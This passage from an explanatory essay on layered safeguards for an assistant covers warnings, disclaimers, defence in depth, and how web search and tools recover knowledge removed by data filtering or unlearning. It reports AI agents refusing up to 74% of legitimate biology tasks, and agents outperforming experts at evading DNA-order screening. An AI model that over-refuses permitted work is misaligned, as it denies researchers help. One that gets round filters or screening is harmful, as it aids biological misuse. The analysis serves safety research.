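The Mental Elf argues that how people write about a painful subject matters more than the warning above it. Its contributors work on guidelines that advise young people to leave out the methods, places and times of self-harm, whether or not a post has a warning. Instagram cannot change a user's photograph, but an assistant writes the text it warns about. The charity could have its assistant leave out such details, which would make a warning less necessary.

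### From photographs to AI answers

All the experiments in the meta-analysis predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the later ones described here used photographs, a film and social media posts, so both groups are indirect evidence about warnings on AI output. A warning probably has much the same emotional effect whoever made the material, but people encounter an assistant's answer differently from a photograph, film or post.

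Someone scrolling through Instagram does not know what the next picture will be, but a father who asks an AI about self-harm expects the answer to mention it. A warning therefore tells him little and leaves less for him to be curious about. It would be more informative for someone who asks what happened to a great-grandfather's regiment and does not expect an account of a massacre. An experiment with AI answers would need to separate these two cases, because testing only questions like the father's could make warnings look less useful than they are.

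Readers can also stop partway through a text, whereas they take in a photograph at once. The assistant could give a plain summary first, then offer the painful details. Readers would then have a better idea of what is coming when they decide whether to continue.

### Do accuracy disclaimers make people too confident?

A disclaimer that an answer may be wrong is meant instead to reduce overreliance. Todkar's August 2026 study, *The Transparency Trap*, argues that it can have the opposite effect. According to the subtitle, AI disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions".

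Todkar wrote 24 short passages of advice on finance, health or AI with the help of an AI model. Half contained persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Some had no disclaimer, and the others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Fifty-two people, most of them highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings, scoring from 1 to 5 how much they trusted a passage, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

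| Disclaimer | Average reported influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold type at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The first row also raises doubts about the measure, because people reported almost as much influence from a disclaimer when none was shown as when one was. They may have misunderstood the question or chosen a number near the middle.

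Todkar's study does not support the claim in its subtitle that disclaimers raise confidence, because it does not compare trust in passages with and without them. It compares trust only by subject and by the presence of persuasive phrases. Participants trusted health passages most (4.15), followed by finance (3.85) and AI (3.84). The evidence for increased confidence consists of written comments, such as one from a participant who thought the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

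To show overconfidence, researchers would also need to count how many people accepted answers known to be wrong, but Todkar measured only trust and perceived accuracy. The disclaimer in the "AI-generated" category described the passage as general information about AI systems, so participants may have been reacting to the subject of AI rather than to the idea that a machine had written the text.

Still, some readers may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the assistant more, as they might trust a person who admits to possible mistakes. A good test would show people the same right and wrong answers with and without a disclaimer, much as Kim and colleagues did with links. If readers accepted more of the wrong answers when they saw the disclaimer, that would support Todkar's claim.

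### Doubt about one particular answer

A developer can have the model express doubt in the answers where it is most likely to be wrong, instead of showing a permanent disclaimer. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and expresses doubt in 20, including 8 of the wrong ones. Then 40% of the answers in which it expresses doubt are wrong (8 of 20), compared with 2.5% of the others (2 of 80). If it expressed doubt at random or in every answer, the reader would learn nothing about which answers to check.

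"I'm Not Sure, But..." (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people rely less on an AI that expresses doubt. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

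Some later evidence comes from records of real conversations, though these cannot show what caused users to act. Biswas and Lin compared how often users checked an answer, challenged it or carried on. The ratio of checking to carrying on was 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to carrying on was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, the first ratio was 8% higher and the second was 14% lower. When the assistant says it is unsure, users seem slightly more inclined to ask for its reasons than to argue with it.

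When an assistant suggested that users verify something, both ratios were almost a quarter higher. Users also checked and challenged answers with disclaimers more often. As with links, though, they might have questioned many of these answers anyway.

Biswas and Lin also found language expressing uncertainty in 62% of Grok's answers, a rough figure from a word-matching program. If a model expresses doubt in most of its answers, readers cannot easily use that doubt to decide which ones to check.

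### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

While some legislators have been working to require accuracy notices, models have largely stopped adding them to medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counted medical disclaimers in the output of models from different years:

| Task | Earliest models counted | Models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
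| Answering medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Interpreting medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

The images included mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. For questions, the share fell from about one answer in four to one in a hundred. The counts stop in 2025, so the share may be higher or lower for the models of late 2026.

Counting the disclaimers in answers also misses notices in the interface, such as the permanent line under ChatGPT's message box. People who use a model through another company's app may not see that line, so the wording of the answer matters more for them.

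The decline does not by itself show that patients are worse off. Even in 2022, about three-quarters of the answers had no disclaimer, and it is uncertain how much the disclaimers in the rest changed what readers did. The paper recommends making disclaimers compulsory in all medical output and adapting them to the severity of the case and the type of question. Adapting them is the more promising recommendation. Unlike "This is not medical advice", a sentence saying that the usual warfarin dose may be unsafe for someone with kidney disease gives the daughter something specific to ask a doctor.

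### Do people stop noticing?

Habituation is a common explanation for why notices fail. People who keep seeing the same message learn that nothing happens after it and stop paying attention. Permanent disclaimers and content warnings from a classifier that flags many harmless answers seem especially likely to have this effect.

Todkar suggests that habituation explains why the banner at the top had the least reported influence on passages in the AI category. But its score was 3.11, only 0.01 below the figure for no disclaimer. A single short survey also cannot show whether attention declines over time, and Todkar leaves repeated exposure to future experiments.

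In the second experiment in *A nervous wait*, 43.8% of participants said they had seen content-warning screens on Instagram before. Their anxiety changed about as much as other participants' did, so there was no sign that familiarity had dulled the reaction. This evidence is weak because it relied on memory and included people who saw only grey masks in the experiment.

A proper test of habituation would follow the same people for weeks and record whether they still read the notice and still catch mistakes. A disclaimer would lose whatever value it had if people stopped noticing it, but getting used to content warnings might at least spare people the anxiety that the warnings cause.

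### Warning people because they want to know

One argument for content warnings is that they let readers choose what they see, whether or not they reduce distress. On this view, a warning has not failed if 85% of people look anyway, as long as they made a choice. Similarly, most diners who read the ingredients on a menu still order the dish, but few people would remove the list for that reason.

Many people want warnings. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024) analysed 198 survey responses from German students and found that 83% favoured warnings before potentially upsetting material. Some of this support may rest on a mistake, since 31% expected warnings to soften their own reaction to the material. But 60% expected warnings to make them feel worse beforehand, so at least 43% favoured warnings despite expecting this effect. The 15 regular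 social media users interviewed for *Understanding Social Media Users' Perceptions of Trigger and Content Warnings* were also generally positive, though they understood and used the warnings in different ways.

*Sending Signals* (Pratt, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested the related argument that a warning shows respect or concern even if it has no other effect. In the study, 738 American students watched short lectures on trauma, some of which began with a trigger warning. The warnings did not improve students' overall opinion of the instructor or the class. Telling students that the classroom was a safe space and that they could disengage if they needed to made the instructor seem more caring, more liberal and more willing to support censorship. In the film study, people in all three groups reported feeling respected, including those who had seen only an age restriction, so the feeling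 cannot be credited to the trigger warnings.

These results weaken the argument from respect but hardly affect the argument from choice, which needs different evidence. Researchers could ask people to predict what lies behind a warning, and later ask whether they were glad they had looked or looked away. They could then compare how many people regretted what they saw with and without the warning.

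There is a little evidence that warnings inform people. In the second experiment of *A nervous wait*, about 90% of people who saw warning screens correctly believed that the screens covered something unpleasant, compared with 45% of those who saw grey masks. But someone who can cope with a picture of a car crash and not with one of self-harm needs to know what kind of unpleasant picture is covered. A developer who defends warnings because they allow informed choice therefore has a particular reason to make them specific.

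Having a choice may also benefit people in ways that a distress scale does not measure. The Mental Elf gives the example that some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have a strongly held cultural prohibition that can be violated by seeing the name or image of someone who has died. A warning before an old family photograph or a historical account is useful to them if it lets them avoid this, even if it makes them no calmer.

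## What happens when the measures are combined?

Filters miss documents, many linked pages do not support the claim beside them, and most people look at the material behind a warning. Developers therefore combine safeguards, a practice engineers call defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that although everyone recommends layers, nobody says how much protection a layer adds.

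### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose one safeguard misses 10% of harmful cases and a second misses 20%. If they fail independently, the second misses 20% of the cases that get past the first, so both miss 2% (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). If they fail on the same cases, everything that gets past the first also gets past the second, and both miss 10%. The second safeguard then adds nothing. One rule covers both results and everything between them:

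share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

The combined miss rate of two safeguards depends on how often the second misses cases that get past the first. A developer cannot find this by testing the second safeguard alone. If the first misses 10% of cases, and the second misses 20% of all cases but half of those that get past the first, together they miss 5%. They would miss only 2% if their misses were independent.

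The difference between independent and coinciding failures grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail one time in ten, which is worse than a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a weaker technique that fails in different circumstances to a stronger one that fails in the same circumstances as the rest.

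Independence is hard to achieve even on purpose. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a task. Code written by AI has the same problem. In a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

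### How independent are filters, links and warnings?

The three measures act at different points, so many of their failures should be unrelated. A gap in a virology filter does not make a reader more likely to ignore a warning. But the multiplication also assumes that each layer guards against the same harm, and these three mostly do not. Dung and Mai apply the multiplication to redundant techniques, each meant to be enough by itself. A virology filter does not prevent a wrong dose of warfarin, and a source link does not withhold instructions for altering a virus. For many harms, only one of the three measures protects the charity in the running example, and if that measure misses 10% of cases, so does the combination.

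The measures can also fail for the same reason. A developer might use the same AI model to label documents for the filter, to judge whether sources support claims, and to decide which answers need a warning. A text that this model misclassifies, perhaps because it is in a language the model handles poorly, could then get past all three. Using models from different companies would help only partly. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, models' errors become more alike as they become more capable.

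The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards separately and together, partly because components that work well alone can create new weaknesses when combined. Training-data filtering and web search can interact in this way.

### When search hands back what the filter removed

If a developer removes virology papers from the training data, the search tool that the assistant needs for source links may still return them.

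O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use such material. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 research-paper abstracts from the collection that defined their filter's target. Each question had to have a single right answer that an expert would know without the abstract, and it had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Every model took the test in two forms, closed-book with only the question and open-book with the abstract in the prompt.

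On the closed-book test, the filtered model scored close to chance. When given the abstracts, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both what a model has learned and the text it is given.

The open-book test always gave the models the right passage, with nothing irrelevant or contradictory beside it. A real assistant has to find the paper, recognise its importance and perhaps combine it with others. The experiment therefore shows that a model can still understand a passage on a subject removed from its training data, but not that search restores everything an unfiltered model could do.

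#### Adding circuit breaking

The team then combined filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. The training aims to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on ordinary text, but to shift it at right angles to its original direction on text about the unwanted subject. This shift is meant to erase the information the activity carried. Because it happens as the model processes text, it should not matter whether the text comes from the user, a search engine or the model's own memory.

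Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the questions correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. They also withstood prompts containing several worked examples better than models with filtering alone. Filtering survives ordinary fine-tuning, which quickly undoes circuit breaking. The two safeguards therefore have partly different weaknesses, as defence in depth requires, but no combination the team tested withstood every attack.

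Circuit breaking resolves the conflict by making the search tool unusable on that subject. If a model cannot process a virology paper, it also cannot explain or cite one for a vaccine researcher.

#### Training a model not to look

Tools also weaken unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a 4-billion-parameter model unlearn facts about public figures, then gave it tools such as web search. The table shows how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's replies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

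| Version of the model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| After unlearning and a second stage of training | Not reported | 47.5 |

With tools, the model that had unlearned the facts gave more of them than the original model did from memory. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model in a simulated setting with search tools. They penalised it for looking up the forbidden facts, penalised it more for revealing them, and rewarded it for answering other questions well. This brought its score on the forbidden facts with tools almost back down to the unlearned model's score without tools. The score on neighbouring facts that the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

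This second stage is meant for developers who release a model's weights and cannot control which tools people connect to it. But like circuit breaking, it is training added to a finished model, and someone with the weights may be able to undo it with further training.

Filtering training data is still useful when a developer can also stop a model from using retrieved material. Monitors miss some requests, and a filter limits what the model can supply from memory when they do. The case for a filter is weaker for closed models, whose developers can monitor both searches and answers, than for open-weight models, which may run without any monitor.

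### Could the person have found it alone?

O'Brien and colleagues respond to their own result by arguing that the model probably offers limited help when a search tool supplies the dangerous information, because a person could use the same tool directly.

The best evidence on this comes from experiments comparing novices who have AI models and the internet with novices who have only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical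 task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with the novices.

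*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, mentions two earlier studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, which found that AI offered no significant gain over the internet alone. It says the newer results suggest that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with hands-on laboratory work.

The reply depends on the assumption that the assistant only finds documents, which is reasonable for a single fact in a single abstract. An agent that works for hours also chooses among papers, applies them, notices errors and tries again. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and evading the screening of DNA orders. Every agent outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. The agents did best where published knowledge and well-documented methods were enough, and a search can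 return that kind of material too.

The reply is therefore weak for long tasks on a computer, since the novices without AI could search the same internet and did far worse. It is stronger for laboratory work, at least with the models of mid-2025, which are much less capable than today's. But these experiments did not use filtered models, so some of the help came from biology the models had learned in training. A direct test would give one group a filtered model with search, a second an unfiltered model with search, and a third only the search engine. If the first two groups did equally well, the filter would add no protection once the model could search.

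### Giving the knowledge back to trusted users

A filtered model's ability to use documents that were not in its training data can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the provider of a closed model keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. The model would then use the removed papers to answer a vaccine laboratory that had proved its identity, but not an anonymous visitor to the charity's website.

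This has some practical advantages over training a second, complete model for approved researchers. The provider can withdraw one document or one user's access at any time, and the answers can link to the papers they came from.

A system also needs something more selective than a block on a whole subject. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave biology agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many agents refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. The refusals usually came from a filter on the provider's side that stopped the request before the agent began to reason about it.

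A controlled database would protect little if the ordinary search tool returned the same papers. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments came from a public index, so a provider would also have to restrict web search for everyone except trusted users. Trusted users may lend their accounts or have them stolen. The proposal fails for models with open weights, because anyone can connect them to their own database. O'Brien and colleagues did not build such a system. Success on questions about single abstracts is also a poor guide to whether a filtered model could support real research, which draws on years of background reading.

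### The charity's three requests

The table shows what happens to the charity's three requests at each layer, assuming the developer filtered dangerous virology out of the training data and the assistant can search the open web.

| Request | Training-data filter | Search and source links | Warning or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a virus spread more easily | Leaves the model little to recall | May return the missing material | Does not deter someone who wants the answer |
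| Whether a warfarin dose suits an elderly mother with kidney disease | No help | Can expose a dose that the source does not support | May prompt the daughter to ask a doctor |
| Why some teenagers harm themselves | Little help, because the risk lies mainly in how the answer is written | Can back up the explanation, but may lead to more distressing pages | Lets the father decide whether to read on |

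Suppose an assistant answering the warfarin question would give a wrong dose in 50 of 1,000 answers, and software that compares each dose with its source catches 40 of them. If readers open the link for a quarter of the remaining ten and notice the error in a third of those cases, they catch about one more, and nine still mislead someone. But if all 50 errors come from an outdated guideline, neither check catches them, because both compare the dose with that guideline.

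Even if the assistant leaves methods of self-harm out of its answer to the father's question, a linked page may include them, and the warning above the answer does not cover that page. The charity could check the linked pages or put a separate warning beside the link.

Links and warnings do not protect against the request about the virus, because both depend on a reader who wants to avoid the harm. A source link may even help a novice who wants the dangerous answer, by making it easier to confirm that the information is genuine. Stopping this user takes a model that refuses, a monitor on searches and answers, or a search tool that cannot reach the material. If the charity already limits its assistant to approved sources to keep out planted pages, it has such a search tool, and the assistant cannot retrieve from the open web what the filter removed from its training data.
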